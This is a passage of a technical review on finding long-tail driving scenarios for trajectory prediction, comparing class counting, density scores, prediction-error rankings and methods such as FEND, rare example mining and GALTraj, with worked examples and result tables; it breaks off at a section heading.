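# Identifying long-tail driving scenarios by prediction error, collision risk and kinematic complexity

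## What does "long tail" mean for driving data that has no classes?

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where a road user (a car, cyclist or pedestrian) will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle needs these forecasts to plan its own path, and most current forecasting models learn from recordings of real traffic. The recordings mostly show routine driving, such as keeping a lane, slowing down for a queue or waiting for a light. The small remainder, which researchers call the "long tail" of driving data, contains the swerves, emergency stops and near-collisions. It matters most for safety, but models learn least from it because there is so little of it.

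"Long tail" has a fairly exact meaning in classification research, but much of that meaning is lost when a model predicts a path instead of a category.

### Counting classes

In classification, a model sorts each example into one of a fixed list of categories, and it learns from examples already labelled with the right category. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, says that in real-world data a few classes typically have a massive number of examples and all the others have only a few. A model trained on such data becomes biased towards the frequent classes, the head, and performs badly on the infrequent ones, the tail. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) treats long-tailed data as a special case of class imbalance, in which the small classes are very numerous and jointly carry a lot of weight. By that definition, a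 medical archive is long-tailed if it has hundreds of rare diseases that together account for many of the patients, but only imbalanced if it has one common diagnosis and one rare one.

The objects in driving data also have a long tail. nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, sorts the objects around the recording car into 23 categories. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report in *nuScenes* that the ratio between the least and most common categories is 1 to 10,000. In KITTI, an older driving dataset, the ratio is 1 to 36. Finding this tail only requires sorting the category counts. The standard remedies, showing the model rare classes more often or giving errors on them more weight during training, also need only those counts. Dataset builders can also collect more examples of rare classes. Wilson, Qi and colleagues made sure that 26 of the 30 object categories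 in *Argoverse 2*, a later and larger driving dataset, had at least 6,000 annotated boxes each.

Trajectories don't come in classes that can be sorted by frequency. A trajectory is a sequence of positions, for example twelve pairs of coordinates at half-second intervals, and no two recorded paths match to the centimetre, so each occurs exactly once in the dataset. Nobody labels trajectories either, because the correct prediction is whatever the car did next, which the recording already contains. This makes training data easy to obtain, but it also means that no label marks a trajectory as rare. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (Makansi, Çiçek et al., 2021) points out that remedies from classification rely on an explicit distinction between frequent and rare classes, which a regression task (predicting numbers instead of a category) does not have.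 *AMD* (Rao, Liao et al., 2025) still lists the lack of explicit labels among the main reasons why long-tail trajectories are difficult to identify.

One can still sort paths into classes and count them. For its *motion prediction* challenge, Waymo sorts the true paths into eight classes by rough direction: stationary, straight, and, for each side, veering, turning or making a u-turn. But which paths turn out to be rare then depends on how the classes are defined. A car that cruises along its lane and a car that brakes hard in its lane both count as "straight". Finer classes would separate them, but if the classes were fine enough, each would contain a single path, and counting could no longer distinguish rare paths from common ones.

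### The prediction task and its error measures

The model receives the position, speed and heading of one road user, the target, at each recent time step. It also receives the same information about the target's neighbours, and a map with lanes and crossings. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a mapping from this history and map to a set of K possible future paths. The model predicts several paths because the past often fits more than one future. A car thirty metres before a junction may go straight on or turn left, and a single path between the two would cross the kerb.

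Evaluators score a predicted path by the distances d₁, d₂, …, d_T, in metres, between the predicted and true positions at each of T future steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances, (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the last one, d_T. When a model outputs K paths, evaluators compute the error of each path and keep the smallest, which gives minADE and minFDE, usually with K as a subscript. A case counts as a miss if none of the K end points lies within a threshold, typically 2 m, of the true end point, and the miss rate is the share of such cases in the test data.

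Suppose a car slows down and turns left. Its positions, in metres ahead of and to the left of where it started, are (9, 0) after two seconds, (14, 3) after four and (15, 9) after six. A model outputs two paths.

| | After 2 s | After 4 s | After 6 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, straight on | (9, 0), 0 m off | (18, 0), 5 m off | (27, 0), 15 m off | 6.7 m | 15 m |
| Path B, wide left turn | (9, 0), 0 m off | (14, 4), 1 m off | (16.5, 11), 2.5 m off | 1.2 m | 2.5 m |

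Here minADE₂ is 1.2 m and minFDE₂ is 2.5 m. The case is a miss because 2.5 m exceeds the threshold. If the model adds a third path that ends 1.5 m from the true endpoint, the case is no longer a miss, even if the model gave by far the highest probability to going straight.

So the "min" versions are lenient. They measure whether the true path is somewhere among the predictions. Only someone who already knows the future can pick out the best prediction, so the metric is also called "oracle", and a vehicle on the road has to plan without that knowledge. For their own model on nuScenes, looking six seconds ahead, Rao and colleagues report a final error of 6.45 m with one path, 2.42 m with the best of five and 1.99 m with the best of ten. With five paths the miss rate is 0.50, in a comparison that this model leads. A shorter horizon reduces the errors even more, and at two seconds they report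 a minFDE of 0.23 m over all samples. An error figure means very little without its number of paths (K) and its horizon, and papers in this field often vary these settings.

### The datasets

Research on long-tail trajectories repeatedly uses three datasets. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 s each, with object positions annotated twice a second. In its prediction task, a model gets 2 s of history and predicts the next 6 s, or twelve positions. ETH/UCY has five pedestrian scenes filmed from above, with 3.2 s of history and 4.8 s to predict. The forecasting part of Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios of 11 s each from six US cities, and the model gets the first 5 s.

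None of the driving data is a representative sample of driving. Caesar and colleagues hand-picked 5.5 hours of nuScenes scenes from about 15 hours of recording, looking for dense traffic, rare objects, manoeuvres such as lane changes, jaywalkers and other potentially dangerous situations, and anything that might be difficult for an automated vehicle. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by members of the dataset's team, acknowledges that this hampers research on active learning, which studies how to choose the most useful data to label, because the dull scenes have already been removed. It also means that "the most dangerous 5% of nuScenes" is 5% of a selection in which people had already looked for danger, so it can't show how often such events happen on an ordinary commute.

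Wilson and colleagues selected scenarios for Argoverse 2 more systematically. Because "much of driving is boring", they ran their fleet's logs through a module that scored each road user by object type, motion, map complexity, the presence of others and its relation to the recording car. A baseline that assumes every vehicle keeps its present velocity misses the true end point in 89% of the Argoverse 2 test cases. For ETH/UCY, by contrast, Makansi and colleagues found that linear extrapolation describes the large majority of cases well. The comparison is loose, because ETH/UCY records pedestrians rather than cars and the prediction horizons differ. Still, a trajectory in the tail of one dataset may well be common in another.

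### Rare, hard to predict, dangerous

Discussions of the long tail tend to treat being rare, hard to predict and dangerous as one property. Makansi and colleagues go further and claim that scenarios become less frequent as they become more complex and safety-critical. Some scenarios do have all three properties. When a child runs into the road and a driver swerves, the event is uncommon, no model could have predicted it from the car's previous two seconds of motion, and someone could have died. If every case were like this, it would hardly matter which property one measured.

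Rao and colleagues argue in the SAIL paper that rarity, prediction difficulty and hazard are correlated but not identical, since a scenario can be rare and trivially easy to predict, or common and extremely hazardous. Everyday traffic has many examples of each property occurring without the others.

Suppose a delivery van reverses the whole length of an empty dead-end lane at a steady walking pace. Few recordings contain such a path, so it is rare. But there is no one in the lane to collide with, and the path is very easy to predict, because extending the last two seconds of motion in a straight line at the same speed gives the next six.

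A car waiting at a red light with no other traffic nearby is in a common and safe situation, but its motion can be hard to predict. Its history is two seconds of standing still, and the forecast depends on when the light changes. If the car starts accelerating at 2 m/s² after one second, it travels 25 m by the end of a six-second window. If it starts after four seconds, it travels 4 m. A model that predicts a single path can be off by 21 m.

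A driving scenario can be dangerous without being rare or hard to predict. For example, one car may follow another on a motorway at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 m, which the follower covers in a third of a second. If the car in front brakes hard, the driver behind cannot react in time to avoid a collision. But while both cars hold their speed and lane, a straight line predicts their motion almost perfectly, and there are thousands of similar cases.

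Makansi and colleagues note that the datasets contain no fatal collisions. Anyone searching them for dangerous trajectories therefore has to infer the danger from what might have happened, because the recorded motion ended safely.

The chosen property therefore determines which trajectories a researcher calls long-tail, and what a model that "handles the long tail" has become better at. Improving forecasts for cars at red lights is useful, but it is different from improving forecasts for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

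### Three scores in place of a label

Recent work replaces the missing label with scores that can be computed for every trajectory. To measure prediction error, researchers run an existing predictor, the reference model, over the data and record the distance between the end of its best path and the true endpoint. Collision risk is based on time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present velocity. The usual score is its inverse, so a higher value means more urgent danger. Kinematic complexity, which the SAIL paper calls state complexity, measures how abruptly a road user moves, using the rate at which its acceleration changes (jerk) and the rate at which its heading changes (yaw rate).

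The first score corresponds to "hard to predict" and the second, roughly, to "dangerous". The third does not correspond to any of the three properties. Abrupt motion is often rare, hard to predict and dangerous, but it is none of these when a taxi driver brakes hard at every light. The van, the waiting car and the tailgater all move smoothly.

The idea of using the three scores together comes from two papers by overlapping teams at the University of Macau. AMD, which Rao and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, uses them to divide the test data into subsets: the trajectories with the highest prediction error, those with the lowest time-to-collision, and four groups of sudden manoeuvres (rapid acceleration, rapid deceleration, sharp lane changes and sharp turns). SAIL, published in April 2026 with co-authors at Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University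 of Science and Technology, turns all three scores into numerical attributes and also uses them in training. The reason to keep all three is that they select sets of trajectories that only partly overlap.

None of the scores measures how often anything happens. For error and risk, the researcher defines rarity afterwards, by ranking all trajectories by a score and taking the top 1% or 5%. This always selects some trajectories, even from an hour of recording in a nearly empty car park, where the cars in the riskiest 5% may be in no danger.

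## What does counting find, and what does it leave out?

Counting the trajectories in each category measures rarity directly, without a prediction model or a definition of a dangerous gap. But the result depends on how the researcher defines the categories, and on where and when the recording cars drove.

### Counting manoeuvres

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) counted manoeuvres in more than 8,000 hours of driving from over ten countries, recorded for the chip maker NVIDIA. Their software traced the car's route on a lane map and labelled a turn wherever the lane ahead branched and a lane change wherever the car crossed into a neighbouring lane. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%.

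They then trained a model that plans a single path three seconds ahead. With the largest training set, its final error was 0.88 m in lane keeping, 1.54 m in lane changes and 1.73 m in turns. The error over all manoeuvres was 0.91 m, which barely reflects the errors in turns, about twice as large as those in lane keeping. Lane changes are rarer than turns, yet the model predicts them better, so rarity alone does not explain the errors.

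*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's motion dataset, describes a measure that balances the score across labelled kinds of behaviour, so that straight driving doesn't hide performance on the others.

Counts also differ between datasets. *MEAT* (2022) found that the first Argoverse dataset consisted almost exclusively of straight driving without lane changes, while Waymo's had more turns and lane changes.

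Counting can label ordinary driving as long-tail if it is rare in the reference dataset. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) built a long-tail dataset from recordings in south-west Germany, using nuScenes as the reference. They ranked kinds of scenario by frequency and treated as long-tail any kind outside the most common ones that together made up 80%. About 88% of nuScenes scenarios take place in daylight, so every night drive is long-tail. The top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h, so overtaking at more than 100 km/h is also long-tail, although it is ordinary on a German motorway.

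Narrow definitions can also make everyday acts look rare. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) picked four kinds of event that each make up less than 1% of the nuScenes training data. Three-point turns, passing parked cars through the oncoming lane, and driving around construction sites are plausible choices. The fourth is moving off after a full stop, which drivers do at every red light, but it accounts for 0.28% of the training samples because only the few frames in which the car accelerates from rest are counted.

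### A worked example

In an invented set of 10,000 trajectories, 9,000 are lane keeping. In 30 of these, the car follows another so closely at speed that they nearly collide. Of the other 1,000, 20 show a car reversing into a parking bay and 980 are turns, lane changes and other manoeuvres. Any class with less than 1% of the data counts as tail.

Counting by manoeuvre puts the parking trajectories in the tail, with 0.2% of the data, and the near-collisions in the head, because they belong to a class that holds 90%. A standard remedy for imbalance is to weight each training example by one over the size of its class, which would give each parking trajectory 450 times the weight of each near-collision.

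Splitting lane keeping by following distance should help, but the result depends on whether the gap is measured in metres or seconds. A gap of under 10 m is dangerous at 30 m/s and normal in a queue at walking pace, so a split by metres puts near-collisions in the same class as many queuing cars. A split by time gap, the distance divided by the follower's speed, separates the two.

| Classes | Class that contains the near-collisions | Share of data | Verdict |
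|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre only | Lane keeping: 9,000 | 90% | Head |
| Lane keeping split by distance | Gap under 10 m: 800 | 8% | Head |
| Lane keeping split by time gap | Gap under 0.5 s: 30 | 0.3% | Tail |

The parking trajectories can also move from the tail to the head if the researcher groups them with 280 other slow manoeuvres, because the combined class then has 3% of the data.

The data do not settle which of these classes are right. Splitting lane keeping by hour of the day could also produce small classes, but they would be of no interest. Splitting it at a time gap of half a second works because people already knew that short gaps are dangerous, so the class definition includes a danger threshold. Rao and colleagues fairly describe traffic risk as a pyramid with rare near-collisions at the top, but to see the pyramid one has to rank trajectories by risk first, because counting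 manoeuvres won't reveal it.

### Letting an algorithm draw the classes

Clustering groups similar trajectories, which avoids having to define classes by hand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) brought this to long-tail trajectory prediction in *FEND*. They shifted and rotated all paths to a common starting point and direction, then trained a small neural network to compress each path, past and future together, into a short list of numbers from which it could reconstruct the path. The K-means algorithm sorted these lists into clusters by repeatedly assigning each list to the nearest of K centres and moving each centre to the mean of its lists. Each path's cluster number served as a substitute class label.

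During training, Wang and colleagues pulled together the model's internal representations of trajectories from the same cluster and pushed apart those from different clusters. Makansi and colleagues had earlier pushed all tail samples into one group. Wang and colleagues reasoned that trajectories can be unusual in different ways, so their method, FEND, separates sudden turns from sudden accelerations. On ETH/UCY, the minFDE over the hardest 5% of test cases was 1.50 m for the base model, 1.32 m with Makansi and colleagues' method and 1.19 m with FEND. The average over all cases stayed at 0.32 m.

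FEND uses prediction error to define the tail. It turns off the extra training term for samples that the model already predicts well, and it selects the test tail by the base model's errors. One could also count the members of each cluster and call the small clusters rare, but FEND sets no cut-off for cluster size.

Counting clusters would still require the researcher to choose K. K-means minimises the total squared distance to the centres, so large groups tend to be split among several centres, while a group of thirty may be absorbed into a neighbouring cluster. The features also leave out other road users. In the worked example, clustering by path would therefore group the tailgating cars with all the other cars that drive straight at a steady speed.

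### Rarity as low density

A third approach drops classes altogether and calls a trajectory rare if few others lie near it. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) defines rarity this way for the path of the recording car. It describes each path by the car's position (two coordinates) and heading at six future steps, which makes 18 numbers, and rescales each number by its spread in the training data. The rarity score s is the average distance from a path a to its K nearest neighbours a₁, …, a_K in the training set:

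s(a) = (‖a − a₁‖ + … + ‖a − a_K‖) / K

Paths that score up to the 90th percentile of the training scores count as ordinary, those between the 95th and 99th as tail, and those above the 99th as out of distribution, meaning that the training data hardly cover them.

The choice of K matters for small groups. Suppose the 20 parking trajectories in the worked example closely resemble one another. With K = 5, each has five near neighbours and scores low. With K = 50, at least 31 of its neighbours must be something other than parking, so the score rises. The near-collisions score low for any sensible K because their paths look like thousands of lane-keeping paths. A density score can only detect rarity in the features it uses, and these features describe the car's own motion but not the car in front.

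### Rare example mining: rare versus hard

The clearest case for treating rarity as a separate measure comes from a neighbouring task, 3D object detection, which means finding the objects in a laser scan and drawing a box around each. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at Waymo worked on detectors that did well on ordinary cars and badly on unusual vehicles, such as flatbed trailers. All of these carry the label "vehicle", so counting labels could not find the unusual ones.

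One experiment tested which tracks were worth labeling by hand, where a track is one object followed through a scene. Researchers gave a detector full labels for 10% of the training data in the Waymo Open Dataset and hid the labels of the other 90%. Human annotators could then label 1,268 of the remaining tracks, about 3%.

Their first method estimates density. For each detected object, they took the list of numbers that the detector computes internally, in which similar objects get similar values, and compressed it. They then trained a normalizing flow, a reversible function f that transforms the cloud of these vectors into a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density of that distribution is known everywhere, and so is the amount by which f stretches or squeezes space around each point x. Together they give the density of the original vector:

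log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det(df/dx)|

The rarity score is −log p(x). The highest scores went to truck loading ramps, a motorcycle underneath a trailer, oversized vehicles, and some boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly. Label errors are rare too, so someone has to check the selection.

In the second method, Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting values and measured how much the detectors' confidence in each object varied. They argue that detectors disagree either because an object is rare, in which case more examples of its kind would help, or because it is hard to detect, for instance when a parked lorry hides most of it, in which case more data would not help. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. To keep the rare objects, the team discarded every object with 200 or fewer laser points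 or at a distance of 50 m or more.

They used vehicles longer than 7 m as a stand-in for rare objects and checked how many each method had selected.

| How the 1,268 tracks were selected | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

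Removing hard objects nearly doubled the disagreement method's yield but hardly changed the yield of the density method, which had selected few hard objects.

The detection results use average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. With machine-made labels for the 90%, the detector scored 0.436 on large vehicles. With human labels for the mined 3%, it scored 0.571, which is 31% higher. A detector trained on all the human labels scored 0.602. Doubling the mined share to 6% closed the gap.

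Selecting tracks by error did not work. Jiang and colleagues tested a method that used the true labels to choose tracks that the detector got wrong or was unsure about. Without the stronger automatic labeller, it scored 0.341 on large vehicles, against 0.355 for random selection and 0.483 for selection by density. It also scored slightly below random selection over all vehicles.

This is good evidence that, in detection, choosing examples by model error can waste an annotation budget. It applies only partly to trajectory prediction, because the filter relies on a physical sign that an object is too hard to detect, namely too few laser points. A car waiting at a red light is in full view, but its next six seconds are still ambiguous. No comparable sign separates ambiguous trajectories from those a model has seen too rarely. Jiang and colleagues left trajectory prediction to future work.

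Later work has kept the distinction between rare and hard episodes and measured how much they overlap. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, trained a model to plan walking paths from 500 hours of street-walking videos. Their rarity score is higher for episodes with infrequent combinations of objects, positions and movements, and they call the top 5% rare. They call an episode hard if its average or final error is among the worst 3%. Of the hard episodes, 24.18% were rare, and of the rare ones, 14.48% were hard. These two shares imply a rare set of about 8% rather than 5%, but with either figure the overlap is well above chance, and most hard episodes are not rare.

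Xia and colleagues also found that extra training on hard examples can help. It cut the average error on a fixed hard test set from 0.286 m to 0.230 m, but raised the error over all test cases from 0.094 m to 0.121 m. Mixing in random examples removed most of that increase and lowered the hard-set error further, to 0.217 m. They did not try extra training on the rare episodes, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have helped more than training on the hard ones. The trajectory predictor CDKFormer uses both criteria, multiplying a rarity score by a difficulty score.

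### How present datasets select by rarity

Dataset builders can count the contents of a scene instead of manoeuvres. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the elements in written descriptions of about 200,000 driving scenes. Each element gets the rarity log((N + α) / (n + α)), where N is the number of images, n the number that contain the element, and α a small constant. With natural logarithms and α ignored, an element in 20 of 200,000 images scores 9.2, and one in half of them scores 0.7. Mao and colleagues added up the scores in each image, with a correction to keep long lists of common objects from producing high totals. They took the top 1.25%, about 2,500 images, and people narrowed these to 1,000.

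Among the rarest elements were police officers, geese and a ship. A police officer directing traffic changes how everyone drives, but a ship in the harbour beside the road usually doesn't. *nuReasoning* (2026) therefore counts an unusual scene as long-tail only if it clearly changes how the car drives, for example by making it brake, wait or steer around something. This excludes the ship, but it also excludes a near-collision that the driver never noticed.

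The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E) is a widely used example of selection by rarity. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present 4,021 segments of 20 s each for testing systems that go straight from camera images to a planned path. They say the scenarios occur with a frequency of less than 0.03% in daily driving. That figure is the share of driving left after selection, not a threshold that each kind of scenario had to meet. In a case study, automatic rules cut 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then kept 30% of that. Waymo's page for the accompanying challenge, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the figure as 0.003%, but the mileage supports 0.03%.

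The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), lists eleven categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign objects on the road, special vehicles, a hand-picked "spotlight" group and others. The criteria within them include cyclists losing control nearby, pedestrians crossing where visibility is low, and vehicles cutting in aggressively. Xu and colleagues selected scenarios using rules that rely on judgements about danger and difficulty, then measured how rarely those scenarios occur.

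Those judgements matter because manoeuvre counts alone would have missed most of this dataset. Most of its segments are labelled as moving straight, a label that also covers hard braking and emergency swerves. About 30% are turns and 10.3% are lane changes.

### Why scarcity still matters

Counting has a practical advantage over the scores used elsewhere in this field, because a count of lane changes stays the same once the definition and the data are fixed, and anyone can check it. A prediction-error score changes with the reference model, and a risk score depends on an assumption about what would have happened next.

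Scarcity also directly causes a model to learn a case badly, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found by experiment in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They sorted 2 million recorded driving examples into 23 scenario types, then added examples of two types while keeping the total constant. For one kind of lane change, increasing the examples from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the average displacement error by 32.9%. For one type of highway merge, increasing them from 643 to 2,569 cut the error by about a quarter. In both cases, the added examples made up less than 1% of the training data.

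Adding more data of every kind would have reduced the error much more slowly. Zheng and colleagues found that, across all scenarios, error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188. At that rate, cutting the error by a third takes about eight times as much data. The comparison is rough, since the exponent describes the average over all scenarios and not these two types, but the difference is large.

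However, Zheng and colleagues had picked the two types because the model performed poorly on them. More examples fixed the weakness, but finding it required measuring the model's error.

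## How does a model's prediction error mark a trajectory as hard?

Scoring trajectories by prediction error doesn't require dividing them into classes. Researchers rank them by the distance between the reference model's predicted end points and the true ones, and call the few per cent with the largest errors hard, or long-tail.

### From an error to a ranking

Rao and colleagues write the score of one trajectory as

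y_e = min over k = 1, …, K of ‖ĉ⁽ᵏ⁾ − c‖

c is the true position at the end of the forecast, ĉ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the end point of the k-th predicted path, and the bars mean straight-line distance in metres. The score is therefore the minFDE of a single trajectory. The reference model is Trajectron++, published in 2020, which represents road users as points in a graph and their interactions as links, and can take a map as input. For testing, Rao and colleagues cut the sorted list at the top 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%.

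The errors are very unevenly spread. In *TrACT*, Zhang, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2024) ran an improved version of Trajectron++ on the vehicles in nuScenes, with 20 paths and a three-second horizon. The final error averaged 0.32 m over all cases, 2.41 m over the top 5% and 4.43 m over the top 1%. By these figures, the top 5% account for about 38% of the total error, and the other 95% average only 0.21 m.

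The number of paths a model predicts affects which cases rank as hardest. Suppose a car waiting at a red light will accelerate at 2 m/s² once the light changes. If it starts after d seconds, it travels (6 − d)² metres by the end of a six-second window, so a start after 2.5 seconds takes it 12.25 m. A model with one path that predicts no movement is off by 12.25 m at the end point, which puts the case near the top of a list ranked by error. A model with five paths can cover "never starts" and starts after four, three, two and one seconds, with end points at 0, 4, 9, 16 and 25 m. Its best path is off by 3.25 m. With enough paths the case drops out of the tail, although the time of the light change is no easier to predict.

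### A Kalman filter as the reference

Makansi and colleagues, who started this line of work in 2021, ranked cases by the prediction error of a Kalman filter rather than a neural network. A Kalman filter is a standard tracking method that estimates a target's position and velocity from its noisy past positions and then extrapolates. The further the road user's motion departs from a straight line, the larger the error. The filter needs no training, so two teams with the same data and settings get the same ranking.

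Makansi and colleagues used the scores for training. They found that a trained predictor's internal representation scattered hard cases among easy ones that resembled them superficially. In one example, a pedestrian walked in one group while following another. The predictor placed this case beside easy cases without that social interaction and wrongly made a similar forecast for it. The researchers therefore added a "contrastive" loss to the training objective, which pulls the representations of two cases together if their Kalman errors differ by less than one threshold and pushes them apart if the errors differ by more than another.

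This lowered the predictor's minFDE from 1.02 m to 0.85 m on the 1% of nuScenes cases with the largest Kalman error, and from 0.32 m to 0.30 m over all cases. Showing the hard cases more often during training instead raised minFDE to 1.33 m on the hardest 1% and 0.37 m overall.

Their results on the pedestrian dataset ETH/UCY show a weakness of the Kalman ranking. The neural predictor's minFDE was 0.87 m over the top 1% and 1.13 m over the top 2%. The second per cent must average about 1.39 m, so the cases that the filter ranked hardest were easier for the network than the ones just below them. A straight-line prediction fails when a pedestrian turns a corner, but a network trained on many such turns may predict the path well.

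For this reason, Wang and colleagues switched to using the neural predictor's own errors to select hard cases. With the same model and data, this change raised the error on the top 1% of ETH/UCY from 0.87 m to 2.54 m. Something similar happened on nuScenes, where three teams have published the same predictor's top 1% error with and without the contrastive loss.

| Who chose the top 1%, and how | Predictor alone | With contrastive loss | Reduction |
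|---|---|---|---|
| Makansi and colleagues, by Kalman error | 1.02 m | 0.85 m | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, by the predictor's own error | 3.09 m | 2.85 m | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, by the predictor's own error, retrained | 4.43 m | 3.09 m | 30% |

All three report the same averages over the whole dataset, 0.32 m without the extra loss and 0.30 m with it. The last two rows also use the same rule for choosing the cases. Zhang and colleagues followed the published instructions, noted the large difference and compared their method mainly with the result they obtained themselves. So which cases count as the hardest 1% of nuScenes depends on the kind of reference model, and possibly on the individual training run.

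Selecting test cases by the baseline's own errors also biases the comparison against the baseline. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, are tested on 1,000 ambiguous cases, and each misses a random 100 by 5 m and predicts the rest exactly. On the 100 cases that A missed, A's average error is 5 m. B missed only about ten of those cases, so its average error is 0.5 m. B looks ten times better only because the cases were selected by A's errors. Real errors are less random than this, but any new method tested on the old model's worst cases gets some of this advantage. Rao and colleagues partly address the problem by also ranking each model on its own worst cases.

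### Reading difficulty from the training curve

A single error measured after training does not show whether the model was still learning a case or had made no progress on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded the minFDE of each nuScenes trajectory after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They sorted the trajectories into four groups by applying one threshold to the error at the last epoch and another to the variance of the error over all epochs. The invented error curves below illustrate this sorting with the paper's nuScenes thresholds of 0.70 for the error and 0.20 for the variance.

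| Error at five points in training (m) | Last error | Variance | Group | Share of nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | Easy | 65.5% |
| 2.5, 1.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | Trained | 19.7% |
| 3.0, 0.8, 2.6, 0.9, 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.78 | Confusing | 11.1% |
| 1.5, 1.4, 1.5, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.00 | Hard | 3.7% |

Ranking by the last error alone would put the "confusing" example above the "hard" one and treat them as the same kind of problem. The training curves distinguish them, because the model's error keeps jumping on the "confusing" example and hardly moves on the "hard" one. The group sizes depend heavily on the thresholds. Across the settings that Zhang and colleagues report, the "hard" group ranges from 1.0% to 4.4% of the data.

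They then retrained the predictor with a contrastive loss that pulls together the representations of trajectories from the same group. This cut the minFDE on the top 1% of nuScenes from 4.43 m to 2.65 m, while the minFDE over all cases changed only from 0.32 m to 0.31 m. The share of top 1% cases with at least one predicted point off the road also fell from 6.5% to 4.0%.

A simpler experiment in the same paper may be more informative. Zhang and colleagues deleted 20% of the training data, all from the "easy" group, and trained the ordinary predictor on the rest. The top 1% error fell from 4.43 m to 3.10 m, while the overall average stayed at 0.32 m. This gain is nearly as large as that from Makansi and colleagues' contrastive loss. Some of it probably comes from the selection effect, because the test cases were chosen for the original predictor's failures on them. Retraining the same model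 on the full data from a new random start would show how much, but Zhang and colleagues do not report such a run.

### A tail that changes during training

Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) treat model-dependence as an advantage in GALTraj, the method presented in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*. They argue that the useful tail for training consists of whatever the current model gets wrong. Trajectories in a small cluster are not necessarily hard to predict, and a Kalman filter's errors are not those of the model being trained.

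One method trains a predictor normally for two thirds of the usual number of epochs, then checks each road user's minADE₆ in every remaining epoch. It labels a road user a tail agent if this error exceeds a fixed threshold, and it labels any scene with at least one tail agent a tail scene. This adds almost no computation, because training already computes these errors.

The set of trajectories with errors above a fixed threshold can shrink as the model improves, unlike the top 5% by error, which is a fixed share of the data. In these experiments, the set above the threshold never exceeded 5% of the training data and shrank as training went on.

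Park and colleagues then generate new versions of the tail scenes with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic traffic by removing the noise in many small steps. Starting from pure noise would mostly produce ordinary driving, because that is most of what the network has learned. So for a tail agent they add noise to the recorded path, up to a quarter of the full schedule, and have the network remove it. The result stays close to the original swerve or U-turn. For road users that interact strongly with a tail agent, they add noise up to 60% of the schedule, so those paths can change more. All other paths start from pure noise, and a correction at each step pushes them back onto the road and away from other vehicles.

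Each generated scene has a new future but keeps the recorded past, which the predictor could memorise. Park and colleagues therefore move the "present" forward by a random amount of up to four seconds, so that part of the generated future becomes input. They add the new scenes to the training set, give older data less weight, and repeat the process. They search for tail scenes only among the recorded data, so the method does not generate new scenes from generated ones.

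They tested this on Waymo's motion dataset with the predictor QCNet. Every training method used the same number of samples per epoch.

| Training method | Average error, top 1% | 99.9th percentile of error | Errors above 5 m | minFDE₆, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.81 m | 8.42 m | 0.42% | 0.654 m |
| Tail scenes shown more often | 4.30 m | 8.01 m | 0.38% | 0.668 m |
| Contrastive loss of Makansi and colleagues | 4.12 m | 6.71 m | 0.31% | 0.613 m |
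| Generated scenes without guidance | 4.56 m | 7.91 m | 0.38% | 0.612 m |
| GALTraj | 3.43 m | 6.05 m | 0.22% | 0.558 m |

The table's top 1% column covers the trajectories on which the standard model's errors were largest, so it favours every other method. The 99.9th percentile has no such bias because it is calculated from each model's own errors. GALTraj lowers the top 1% error by 29% and the 99.9th percentile by 28%, which suggests that most of its gain does not come from selection bias.

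The guidance also matters. Freely generated scenes hardly help on the tail, and when Park and colleagues stopped anchoring the generated paths to the recorded ones, the 99.9th-percentile error rose back to 7.56 m. Dropping the corrections that keep road users on the road and apart from each other raised the tail error less (to 6.52 m) but removed most of the improvement across all cases.

The method also helped on other data and with another predictor. On Argoverse 2, the top 1% error fell from 4.47 m to 3.76 m. With the predictor MTR on Waymo's data, it fell from 7.71 m to 5.87 m. Training takes up to 36% longer per epoch, but the method adds no computation once the car is on the road.

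GALTraj's tail is useful for training but is a poor catalogue of difficult scenarios. A scene leaves the tail as soon as the model learns to predict it, and a different predictor would have produced a different tail.

### Why a model gets a trajectory wrong

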